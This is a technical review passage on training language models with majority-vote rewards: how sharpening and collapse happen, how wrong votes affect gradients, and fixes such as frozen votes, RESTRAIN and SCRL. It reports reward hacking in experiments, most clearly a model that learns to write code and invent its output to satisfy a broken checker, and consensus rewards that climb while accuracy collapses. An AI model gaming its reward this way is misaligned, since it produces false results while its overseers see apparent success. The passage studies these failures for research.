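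## Repeating the loop: sharpening and collapse

Crescent collects its votes once, before training starts. If the loop repeats, the next votes come from the trained model, so an answer that became more common in one round is more likely to win the next. This feedback moves probability onto responses the model already favours, which researchers call *sharpening*. In many long runs, accuracy rises for a while and then falls, even though the consensus reward keeps climbing. This fall in accuracy is called *collapse*. A short calculation explains the sharpening but not the collapse.

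### The odds of the majority answer

He and colleagues work out what one round does to a single question. Let $p$ be the probability that a response ends in the majority answer, and suppose that training maximises the consensus reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the model that began the round. If training continues until it reaches the best possible policy, the new probability of each response is its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the total is one. The consensus reward $r$ is either 1 or 0, so

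$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. For $\beta=1$ the factor is about 2.72, so a majority answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three rounds. It rises just as fast if it is wrong, and a correct answer that started at 0.20 would then fall to 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02.

Softer rewards such as EMPO's, which depend on each answer's share of the samples, slow this down. If a model gives two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, one round of majority voting with $\beta=1$ raises the leading answer's probability to 0.80, while one round of EMPO raises it to 0.65. The difference in reward grows as the leading answer becomes more likely, so later rounds of EMPO increase its odds by a larger factor.

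Sharpening depends heavily on which model the penalty is measured from. He and colleagues measure the divergence from the model at the start of each round, so $k$ rounds multiply the odds by $e^{k/\beta}$, as much as a single round with a penalty $k$ times weaker. A penalty measured from the frozen starting model would limit the sharpening. With $\beta=1$ and a stable majority, the best policy would have $p=0.64$ after any number of rounds. In practice the penalties are too weak to limit sharpening this way. Shafayat and colleagues use a coefficient of 0.001, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{1000}$, and He and colleagues' default settings have no penalty.

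### Convergence to the first majority

He and colleagues use the odds formula to prove that $p$ approaches 1 as the loop repeats, assuming that the same answer wins every vote and that each update raises $p$. The shortfall $1-p$ shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round, and the policy approaches the starting model restricted to responses that end in the initial majority answer.

A rising probability is not enough for this conclusion. The sequence 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, which halves its distance to 0.60 each time, satisfies both assumptions and never passes 0.60. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that every update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance between the current $p$ and the round's optimum. With this condition $p$ does approach 1. The proof's intermediate bounds still need correcting, because they hold only in the limit. In the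 example with $\beta=1$, they would put $p$ at 0.78 or more after one fully optimised round, when it is actually 0.64. A bound that holds from the start is

$$1-p_k\le(1-\eta c)^k\,(1-p_0),\qquad c=\frac{(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,p_0}{1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,p_0}.$$

The stated rate also requires $\eta=1$, meaning that every round is fully optimised. If $\beta=1$ and each update moves only a tenth of the way to the fully optimised policy, the shortfall eventually shrinks by about 6 per cent per update instead of 63. The description of the final policy also assumes that updates leave the majority responses in their original proportions. Full optimisation does this, but ordinary gradient steps can favour one line of reasoning over another that reaches the same answer.

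Assuming that the same answer keeps winning is a strong assumption when there are few votes. Suppose two answers have probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The less common one wins a majority of five votes 41 per cent of the time. A fully optimised round with $\beta=1$ then raises its probability to 0.69, so it will win most later votes. Smaller updates reduce this risk because they average over more votes.

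He and colleagues checked the theorem with 1,024 responses per vote, training on one MATH problem at a time for 50 steps. On all four problems they tried, the winning answer never changed, and its probability rose from 7–15 per cent to 98.5–99.8 per cent. But its odds did not grow by a constant factor. On one problem they grew by about 12 per cent a step at first, 61 per cent a step between steps 15 and 20, and 14 per cent a step after that.

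### Sharpening as a way to find good answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that training on a model's own output can help, even though it adds no information, because a model can be better at judging responses than at producing them. Computing the probability that a model gives to a particular response is easy, but finding its most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A loop can sample many responses, keep the one that scores best and train the model to produce that one directly. The gain comes from doing this search during training instead of repeating it for every question.

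In their framework, a frozen base model assigns each response a *self-reward*. A model is sharpened if, for all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts, it puts at least $1-\delta$ of its probability on the response with the highest self-reward. Most of the theory uses the simplest self-reward, $\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$, so the target $y^*(x)$ is the base model's most probable response. Majority voting also fits the framework if a response's self-reward is the total probability of all responses with the same answer.

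The cost depends on *coverage*, or how much probability the base model already gives to its best response:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

If the best response has a probability of 0.01 on every prompt, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 100, and it takes 100 draws on average to find that response.

The fine-tuning version draws $N$ responses per prompt, keeps the most probable one and trains on it. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the complexity of the model class, it needs about $C_{\text{cov}}/(\delta\epsilon^2)$ samples in total. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples from the base model and reads its probabilities can do much better. This makes fine-tuning optimal if the model being trained can represent the selected responses and $\delta$ is a constant. Setting $\delta$ just below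 one half is enough, because a response with more than half the probability is the one the model gives with the randomness turned off. The bound does not apply to methods that draw more samples for harder prompts, which reduces the factor $1/\epsilon^2$ to $1/\epsilon$.

Any one solution of several hundred words has a tiny probability, so coverage of exact wordings is poor. Huang, Block and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their results for responses that are only close to the best. Coverage is much less of a problem for majority voting. If the most common answer has a probability of 0.40, five samples include it 92 per cent of the time, and the difficulty is recognising it as the most common.

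Reinforcement learning can do better than fine-tuning when coverage is poor, but only if it explores. An algorithm that trains on pairs of responses from the base model needs about as much coverage as fine-tuning does, and also needs the best response to be clearly more probable than the runner-up. Online exploration samples from the model as it changes and adds a bonus for unfamiliar responses. The number of samples needed then depends on how much can be learned about some responses from the scores of others, and no longer on $C_{\text{cov}}$. For a simple class of models described by $d$ known features, fine-tuning can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with $d$, while exploration needs only a polynomial number. Exploration still requires a clear margin between the best response and the rest. Huang, Block and colleagues did not test exploration on a language model.

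They did test fine-tuning, with 50 responses per prompt. It improved the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi3.5-Mini by 19 per cent on MATH, 12 per cent on a set of logic puzzles and 2 per cent on GSM8K, compared with the model before fine-tuning, answering with the randomness turned off. These are relative gains for the best checkpoint of each run, so they somewhat overstate the improvement. In some of their experiments without training, choosing from more samples lowered accuracy, partly because short responses are more probable and the selected responses left out the reasoning.

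In this framework the self-reward always comes from the frozen base model, so the target stays fixed. If a loop instead takes a new vote after every update, its target can shift as the model changes.

### Runs that rise and then fall

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition problems from the DAPO project, using GRPO with eight responses per question and a consensus reward based on votes. They trained a second model the same way with gold rewards and tested both on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, an easier competition. Early in training, the model trained on votes did at least as well as the one trained on gold answers. Later, its consensus reward kept rising but agreed with the gold reward less and less often, and its test accuracy fell.

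To rule out poor tuning, they varied the sampling temperature, the update batch size, the KL penalty and the number of responses per question. Some settings lasted much longer than others, but nearly all eventually degraded. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data.

Shafayat and colleagues saw much the same with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On MATH and older AIME problems, training on votes matched training on gold answers. On the DAPO problems, the model trained on votes improved at a similar rate at first, but it peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about 75 per cent of the final accuracy reached with gold answers, and then declined. The model trained on gold answers kept improving. Training on votes for more than two passes through MATH also led to collapse.

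Other rewards based on the model's own confidence fail differently. In He and colleagues' comparison, rewarding a response's total probability made responses too short. Huang, Block and colleagues found the same bias when selecting responses without training. Rewarding low entropy produced repetitive text. Majority voting degraded more slowly than either.

He and colleagues also examined whether training corrects mistakes or only makes the model surer of its answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH problems for 100 epochs, using a response's average log-probability as the reward instead of a vote. With randomness turned off, the model's answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave, whether right or wrong.

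### Why sharpening alone would level off

He and colleagues attribute collapse to the amplification that their theorem describes, but the theorem predicts a plateau. Suppose the model's most likely answer has a probability of 0.40 on each of 100 questions and is right on 60 of them. On the other 40, the right answer has a probability of 0.20. A single response is then right 32 per cent of the time. With $\beta=1$, sharpening raises this to 43 per cent after one round and 52 per cent after two. With more rounds it approaches 60 per cent, the starting model's accuracy when it takes a majority vote over many responses.

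With other numbers, accuracy can dip along the way, but it still ends at the starting model's majority-vote accuracy. It can fall to near zero only if majority votes that used to be right become wrong, which the theorem's first assumption rules out. That assumption failed in SeRL, where Llama ended its responses with 0 whatever answer its working had reached.

The timing of the collapse also fits the theorem badly. The theorem is about repeated votes on the same question, but Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step, so by step 600 their model had been through fewer than 10,000 of the 17,398 DAPO problems and would have seen few if any of them twice. Most of the damage must have come from training on some questions changing the model's answers to others. This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every question, and a derivation for one question leaves that effect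 out.

In one of He and colleagues' checks, collapse occurred even though the votes never changed. They sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 questions, computed the rewards once, and made 1,024 updates from them. The consensus reward reached 1, as the odds formula predicts, but accuracy on the three competitions fell to zero, which the formula does not explain. The stale samples are a likely cause. Crescent's old samples did no comparable damage, but He and colleagues used much smaller batches and also penalised the losing responses.

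He and colleagues found that whether training collapsed depended on the number of problems. They trained on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Runs on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those on 512 or more collapsed. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of 0.057 from the starting model, about half that of the model trained on 512. The researchers suggest that a small set leads the model to memorise isolated answers without changing its general behaviour.

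GRPO's arithmetic suggests a further reason, because without a KL penalty, questions on which all the model's sampled answers agree contribute nothing to training. The answers to a set of 32 questions can become unanimous quickly, and then training almost stops, whereas a large set keeps supplying questions on which the answers differ. Training on a small test set, as TTRL does, is therefore safer than training on a large general one. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on the 40 AMC problems improved accuracy without collapse.

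### Which models last

How long the consensus reward keeps matching the gold reward depends heavily on the starting model. In runs by He and colleagues on the DAPO problems, the two rewards had almost stopped matching by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model already fine-tuned on long reasoning, they still matched more than 80 per cent of the time at the end of the run.

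He and colleagues measure this with the *model collapse step*, the training step at which the consensus reward matches the gold reward for fewer than 1 per cent of responses. With settings chosen to speed up failure, the seven models they tested collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with gold rewards, and the collapse step predicted those gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did. The test used an estimated 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for the full gold-reward runs.

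Seven models from three families are a small sample, and differences between the families could produce much of the correlation. He and colleagues also describe the test as needing no gold labels. Training does not use them, but the definition compares the consensus reward with the gold reward, so someone still needs the labels to know when the threshold has been crossed.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 questions with the majority-vote reward, varying the subject as well as the model. The mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved on both mathematics and science. The general Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a time but collapsed after 500 steps, and other models failed to improve. These failures occurred even though the conditions favoured voting, since Rahman and colleagues had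 used gold answers to remove questions that a model always or never solved in 16 attempts.

They trace the difference to *reasoning faithfulness*, the extent to which the written steps support the final answer, as judged by another language model. When they trained models on only eight mathematics questions with gold rewards, Llama reached its maximum reward after 55 training steps and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 302, yet Qwen improved far more on new problems. Llama's responses were more varied but often reached the right answer by steps that did not justify it, so variety alone is a poor guide to whether a model will keep learning.

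Rahman and colleagues then tried to make Llama3.2-3B more like Qwen before starting reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on 43,500 problems with full reasoning traces allowed it to improve under the majority-vote reward, while fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not. The improvement was larger when the model had first trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The experiment shows that a majority-vote reward can improve a model after training that supplies good reasoning from another source. The traces raised faithfulness, but this may not have caused the improvement, because they also trained the model to write long solutions and gave it thousands of verified examples.

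### A proxy that moves with the policy

Much of this is familiar from reinforcement learning. Programs trained on a *proxy reward*, an imperfect stand-in for the real goal, often improve at first and later learn to score well without achieving that goal. The usual precautions, watching how far the policy has drifted and stopping early, also apply here. In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, the consensus reward and the KL divergence from the base model jumped when accuracy began to collapse. They recommend using a small set of labelled problems to choose when to stop, which works but requires some of the gold answers that the method was meant to do without.

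Reinforcement learning also tends to reduce entropy, and He and colleagues found that this happened faster with votes than with gold rewards. The base models in their comparison began with more entropy than the fine-tuned ones but collapsed sooner. Entropy can also rise during collapse. After Shafayat and colleagues' run failed, the model wrote nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question. The consensus reward scores only the final answer, so the answers can lose their variety while the text before them becomes more varied.

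The consensus reward is unusual because the policy can change the labels. A reward model trained on human preferences makes mistakes, but it normally stays fixed while the policy trains against it. If the labels come from fresh votes, a model that answers 0 to everything is rewarded on every question, whereas with gold answers it would be rewarded only on questions whose answer is 0.

Training with a reliable check is different, because a wrong answer still fails the check even if it becomes more common. *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* analyses repeated fine-tuning on responses that pass such a check. This process also has a feedback loop, since a better model produces more acceptable responses and so more training data, but the loop ends in saturation, when further rounds add little.

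### Freezing, softening and withholding the vote

An obvious fix is to take all the votes from the starting model and keep the resulting labels throughout training. Answering 0 to everything then no longer earns a high reward. Shafayat and colleagues proposed this approach. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) compared it with TTRL and with their own method. They trained two models on about 14,000 of the DAPO problems and tested them on four mathematics and two science benchmarks.

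| Average over six benchmarks (per cent) | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.0 | 19.2 |
| TTRL | 42.2 | 30.6 |
| Votes frozen at the start | 43.1 | 32.8 |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0 | 35.8 |
| GRPO with gold answers | 51.4 | 39.6 |

Freezing the votes helped only a little, because it keeps the labels from getting worse but doesn't correct the many that are wrong from the start. In these results, errors in the first votes reduced accuracy more than later changes in the votes did.

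RESTRAIN treats every sampled answer as a possible label and computes a GRPO update for each one, giving more weight to answers with more votes. If the answers about Tom's apples are 6, 6, 6, 5 and 7, and the weights are proportional to the votes, each response ending in 6 gets an advantage of 0.29 instead of the 0.82 it would get from a majority vote. The others get −0.44 instead of −1.22. The update here has the same direction as the majority-vote update but is about a third of the size. RESTRAIN also gives less weight to questions on which the starting model's answers disagreed, and fixes these weights before training begins.

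When agreement on a question is very low, RESTRAIN gives every response the same negative advantage. Yu and colleagues intend this to push the model toward other lines of reasoning. The same penalty applied to every group of responses would have no effect on average, for the same reason that a baseline has none. Because only groups with little agreement receive it, the average update makes such groups less likely, so the penalty is partly another reward for agreement.

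On Qwen3-4B-Base, RESTRAIN's average score across all benchmarks came within half a point of training with gold answers. On the four mathematics benchmarks it averaged 46.1 per cent, a large improvement over TTRL's 40.0 but below the 49.0 for gold rewards. Higher science scores narrowed the overall gap, above all on MMLU-STEM, where RESTRAIN scored 80.9 and the gold run scored 73.7. Training on mathematics problems is unlikely to have taught the model that much science, so it probably helped the model use knowledge it already had.

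Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems written by language models, which is closer to a full self-training loop. RESTRAIN averaged 49.5 per cent and TTRL, which uses fresh votes, averaged 41.8. Frozen votes did slightly worse, averaging 41.4. Training on labels from the stronger, fully trained Qwen3-4B gave 53.0.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, withhold the positive label when a vote is unconvincing. They point out that GRPO gives the largest advantages to the weakest majorities. If a fraction $f$ of responses have the winning answer, each of those responses gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, which is 3 when $f=0.1$ and 0.33 when $f=0.9$. The combined positive weight is the same in these two cases because the weak majority has fewer responses. The weak vote is still riskier, since its label is much more likely to be wrong.

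Their method, selective-complementary reinforcement learning (SCRL), accepts a majority answer only if it has at least 37.5 per cent of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 32 responses, that means at least 12 votes and a lead of at least five. SCRL also penalises answers with less than 12.5 per cent of the votes, but only if the model was more uncertain than average while writing the responses that led to them. The uncertainty condition is meant to protect rare but correct answers. Rewards grow with the size of the majority and are slightly lower for responses written with more uncertainty.

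Yan and colleagues trained each model on the test questions themselves, without answers, as TTRL does. With 32 responses per question, SCRL raised the average over five benchmarks from TTRL's 33.1 per cent to 34.7 for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 41.6 to 49.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the second gain came from one benchmark, Minerva, where SCRL reached 41.6 per cent and TTRL peaked at 14.5 before degrading. TTRL's decline shows that accuracy can fall even on the questions a model is trained on. Over the other four benchmarks, the larger model's average gain was 2.8 points. For the smaller model, SCRL did worse than TTRL on Minerva, by 2.1 points with 32 responses and by 4.0 with 64.

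The comparison between SCRL and RESTRAIN is inconclusive. On Llama-3.1-8B, SCRL scored 21.9 per cent on AIME 2024 and 36.1 on AMC, while RESTRAIN scored 16.7 and 40.0. Both methods act mainly on questions where the model's answers disagree, and neither can identify a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. If a model started answering 0 to every question, its votes would pass SCRL's thresholds and avoid RESTRAIN's penalty.

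## Shared parameters: why wrong votes can still help

Researchers call a policy *tabular* if it keeps separate parameters for every question, like a table with one row per question, so that training on one question doesn't affect the others. The convergence theorem applies to tabular policies and implies that their accuracy can't rise above the starting model's majority-vote accuracy, a ceiling that real models do exceed.

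### Gains that separate questions cannot produce

*TTRL* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 500 questions of MATH-500 without their answers. The accuracy of single responses rose from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent, and the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 responses (maj@64) rose from 66.4 to 85.2. After training, a single response was right more often than the vote had been before. In a tabular model with stable majorities, neither figure could pass 66.4. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others, which could not happen in a tabular model.

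Part of this gain probably comes from the model learning to finish its answers promptly. When the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained separately on each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, its starting accuracy was 25.9 per cent on the easiest level and 36.3 per cent on the middle one. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. A model that does worse on easy problems than on harder ones is probably rambling or failing to state an answer. After training, accuracy on the easiest level was 71.2 per cent and the average response had fallen to 624 tokens. Finishing promptly helps on every question, so the model can learn it from votes on some questions and apply it to all of them.

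He and colleagues tested for transfer between individual problems by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six MATH problems, one at a time, with the same log-probability reward as in their 25 single-problem runs. On all six, the response with the highest reward was usually wrong. Yet the model's answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. These were the two problems that the 25 runs had corrected, so they were not a random choice. The runs had corrected them because the model's most confident responses to them were usually correct.

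For another experiment, which used votes, they picked 32 DAPO problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40 per cent of 64 votes. During training, a vote over eight responses matched the true answer once or twice in a few early steps, and never after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

Sharpening that carries over from one question to another could explain both of He and colleagues' results. If training on a wrong answer makes the model put more probability on its most likely answer to questions in general, its accuracy improves on every question where that answer was already right. But sharpening alone would not turn a wrong majority into a right one, so it cannot explain the rise in maj@64.

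*TTRL* offers a different explanation, called "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, only 37 per cent of the initial vote labels were correct, but 92 per cent of the rewards were, because most wrong responses differ from a wrong label and so correctly receive 0. However, the share of correct rewards is a poor guide to what the model learns. Suppose 10 of 64 responses give the same wrong answer, 2 give the right one and the other 52 are scattered. Those 52 responses receive the correct reward, but the update still strengthens the wrong answer and weakens the right one. Giving all 64 responses a reward of 0 would be correct for 62 of them, yet the model would learn nothing.

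### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, look at the whole batch instead of the single question. A training step adds up the gradients from all $B$ questions in the batch and applies the total to parameters that every question uses. Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be the total under gold rewards and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the total under the consensus reward, both for the same responses. The two rewards agree wherever the majority is right, so the totals differ only because of questions with a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues split the vote's update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

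$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_\perp .$$

*Shrinkage*, $\beta$, is the share of the gold update that is missing from the update based on votes. It acts much like a lower learning rate. *Misdirection*, $E_\perp$, is the part of the vote-based update that is perpendicular to the gold update, and $R=\|E_\perp\|/\|G_{\text{gold}}\|$ is its relative length. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is $(1-\beta)/\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+R^2}$. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For Qwen3-4B-Base before training, $\beta$ was −0.055 and $R$ was 0.43, so the cosine was 0.93 and the angle about 22 degrees.

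How much misdirection a large batch retains depends on how the errors add up. Take $B$ vectors of typical length $s$, and let $\rho$ be the average alignment between pairs of them. Their sum has length

$$s\sqrt{B\,\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big)} .$$

If $\rho$ is zero, the vectors partly cancel and the length of their sum grows as $\sqrt B$, as in a random walk. If $\rho$ is positive, the part they have in common accumulates, and beyond about $1/\rho$ vectors the length grows in proportion to $B$. Gold gradients have a common part because much of what helps on one mathematics problem helps on the next. If the errors from wrong votes have no common part, the sum of the gold gradients grows faster than the sum of the errors.

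Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions have a wrong majority, and the errors are typically as long as the gold gradients. With alignments $\rho_e$ among the errors and $\rho_g$ among the gold gradients,

$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

The table uses $\varepsilon=0.3$ and $\rho_g=0.02$, which is close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B-Base.

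| Misdirection R, 30 per cent of majorities wrong | 16 questions | 256 questions | 4,096 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with no common direction | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Errors as aligned as the gold gradients | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

In the simplest case, mistakes independently flip each gold reward with probability $\varepsilon$, so a reward of $r$ becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r+\varepsilon$ on average. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant, so the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{gold}}$. With 20 per cent of rewards flipped, the average update still points in the gold direction but is 60 per cent as large.

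Wilson and colleagues conclude that incoherent errors stop misdirecting the update once the batch is large enough, however often the labels are wrong. That is true, but the errors also shrink the update, and the formula for $R$ puts no limit on the shrinkage. At a flip rate of one half, only noise is left of the gold update. Votes also differ from independent flips, because a wrong vote misjudges every response that gives the winning answer and every response that gives the right one. Only measurement can show whether such errors share a direction.

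### What the gradients show

Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response, which let them compute the update for any reward from the same samples. Two gold updates from separate halves of the questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, because most of a question's gradient is specific to that question. To correct for this noise, they took the cosine between the vote's update on one half and the gold update on the other, then divided it by the geometric mean of the gold–gold and vote–vote cosines. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the vote–gold cosine was 0.360 and the gold–gold and vote–vote cosines were 0.371 and 0.352, so the corrected cosine was very nearly 1.

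On five Qwen and Llama models, the corrected cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013 (sampling error can push the estimate above 1). The estimates are less precise for the Llama models, and for the 3-billion-parameter one the interval extends down to 0.92, which would be an angle of about 23 degrees.

A question's own label has very little effect on how training changes the model's output on that question. In batches of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient caused between 0.09 and 0.38 per cent of the change in its output on two Qwen3 models, and 0.83 per cent on Llama-3.2-3B in batches of 64. The rest came from other questions. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority vote was wrong on 76 of the questions that Wilson and colleagues analysed. They calculated that a small step along the vote's update would still raise the gold reward on 82 per cent of those questions.

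The errors also had almost no common direction. Gold gradients from different questions had an average cosine of 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The average for the vote's errors was at most 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards. The gold signal becomes larger than the part specific to each question at a batch size of roughly 40 to 70, smaller than most training batches. Crescent's batches of 128 would also be large enough if its gradients are similar.

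Wilson and colleagues corrupted gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways to separate the number of errors from their pattern. They either flipped rewards at random or applied one rule to all questions, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

| Corrected cosine with the gold update | 10 per cent flipped | 20 per cent | 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
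| Random flips | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Flips by a shared rule | 0.77 | 0.29 | −0.13 |

Random flips left the direction intact, but the rule ruined it at the same error rate by pushing the model towards short responses everywhere. The majority vote gave 7.5 per cent of these responses the wrong reward and had a cosine of 0.997.

These cosines exclude many of the questions on which votes do worst. Wilson and colleagues used only questions with both right and wrong responses, 164 of the 256 for Qwen3-4B-Base, because gold rewards produce no gradient on the others. When they added the remaining 92, the corrected cosine was 0.985, but misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Their figures also imply that the part of the vote update along the gold update grew from about 1.06 to 1.44 times the gold update's length, so votes on questions the model never solved still pushed it partly in the gold direction.

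Formatting could explain this. Both rewards give 0 to a response without a readable answer, and a third of the untrained model's responses had none. Even a vote for a wrong answer therefore teaches the model to state a readable answer. Some of the direction shared by votes and gold rewards probably comes from this habit rather than from better mathematics. That would also fit the gains He and colleagues got from 32 wrongly labelled problems.

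### From one update to a training run

To see what happens over many steps, Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same mathematics problems, once with rewards from votes and once with gold rewards. Each step used 256 questions, with 16 responses per question. They tested both models on MATH-500, which had almost no overlap with the training problems.

The untrained model's majority vote was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, 13 of those 66 majorities had become right, and 3 of the other 68 had become wrong. Some majorities would change even without training, because a second set of samples can give a different vote. To estimate how often this happens, Wilson and colleagues split one model's responses in half and found that 4 of 55 wrong majorities became right. At that rate, about 5 of the 66 would become right by chance,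 so training repaired perhaps 8 problems. The counts are small, but a tabular model would have repaired none, because it never trained on these problems.

On all 500 problems, training on votes raised majority accuracy over 64 responses (maj@64) from 0.747 to 0.772, while training on gold rewards raised it to 0.845. Single-response accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with gold rewards. Votes produced about 90 per cent of the gold gain in single-response accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting, on new questions as well as old ones.

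If the two updates point the same way at every step, it is odd that the runs end so far apart. Wilson and colleagues doubled the vote run's batch to 512 questions, but after 10 steps its maj@64 on the hardest problems was 0.545, compared with 0.582 for gold rewards with the usual batch. The difference is within the margin of error, but the larger batch showed no sign of closing the gap. A larger batch only averages out errors within a step, so it can't remove errors that recur from one step to the next.

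The errors do recur slightly. Over nine steps, the errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for gold gradients and 0.001 for random rewards. Their sum grew as the number of steps to the power 0.594, while errors of the same sizes with random signs would have given 0.540. If the average cosine stays at 0.03 as the model changes, the formula for sums of vectors implies that this alignment would start to dominate after about 33 steps, and the errors would then grow as fast as the signal. This extrapolates well beyond the nine steps measured.

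Old labels weaken the update. At step 20, labels from the untrained model were right on 33 per cent of questions and fresh votes on 35 per cent. But measured along the direction of the gold update, the update from the old labels was only 63 per cent as large as the gold update, compared with 98 per cent for fresh votes. The old labels added only a little misdirection (0.29 compared with 0.24). Most of the loss is therefore shrinkage, which slows learning without misdirecting it. That may be why frozen votes did about as well as fresh ones in Yu and colleagues' longer runs. It also suggests that Crescent, whose labels all come from the starting model, learns more slowly than it could.

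The full training runs cover one model and at most 26 steps, far too few to reach the point where Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run began to decline. The gradient measurements also leave out the rescaling that optimisers such as AdamW apply, which could give some directions more weight than others.

### When errors have a common direction

Experiments with faulty answer checkers support the distinction between scattered and shared errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on decimal sums with a deliberately broken checker. Random mistakes slowed learning but hardly affected the final accuracy. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled below its normal level. When it accepted any response containing "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write code and invent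 its output. Few responses contained "python" at first, so the checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the collapse.

Scattered errors can be harmful, however. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on whole questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 with 40 per cent of questions reversed, compared with 75.9 without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent. The expected update has the right direction in both cases, so successful training also depends on the noise around that update, and some models tolerate less noise than others.

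A model's own wrong answers are particularly plausible labels. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training on such answers after checking that they were wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, and was 9 points lower on MATH-500 when all the labels were wrong. Training on wrong votes can therefore be better than no training but still much worse than training on right answers.

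Shared parameters can also overturn a majority whether or not it is right. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained models with a majority-vote reward on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro until one option had a probability of 95 per cent. The initial favourite won 83 per cent of the time when models were trained on each question separately, but only 68 per cent when they were trained on 64 questions together. They could predict this before training by measuring how strongly an update to each answer affects the others. The same calculation predicted which option letters would become more common, with a correlation of 0.97. Some of the influence between questions was thus a drift towards particular letters, regardless of the questions' content.

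In Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, such a drift is the cause of collapse. Ding analyses $N$ questions with two possible answers each. The model's preference on each question is the sum of a part specific to that question and a part common to all of them. Every question's own part receives $1/N$ of the training signal, while the common part receives the signal from all $N$. As long as the questions are undecided, any accidental lean towards one answer feeds on itself through the common part. With more questions, each takes longer to settle, and the lean has more time to grow. It takes over when the number of questions exceeds roughly

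$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,G},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial lean, $\lambda$ is the strength of the common part, and $G$ is larger when the starting model is less confident. In one set of simulations with $\lambda=0.1$, the threshold was about 536 questions, and halving $\lambda$ more than quadruples it. The formula offers a reason why He and colleagues' runs collapsed on large training sets but not on small ones, although Ding did not measure $\lambda$ for their model.

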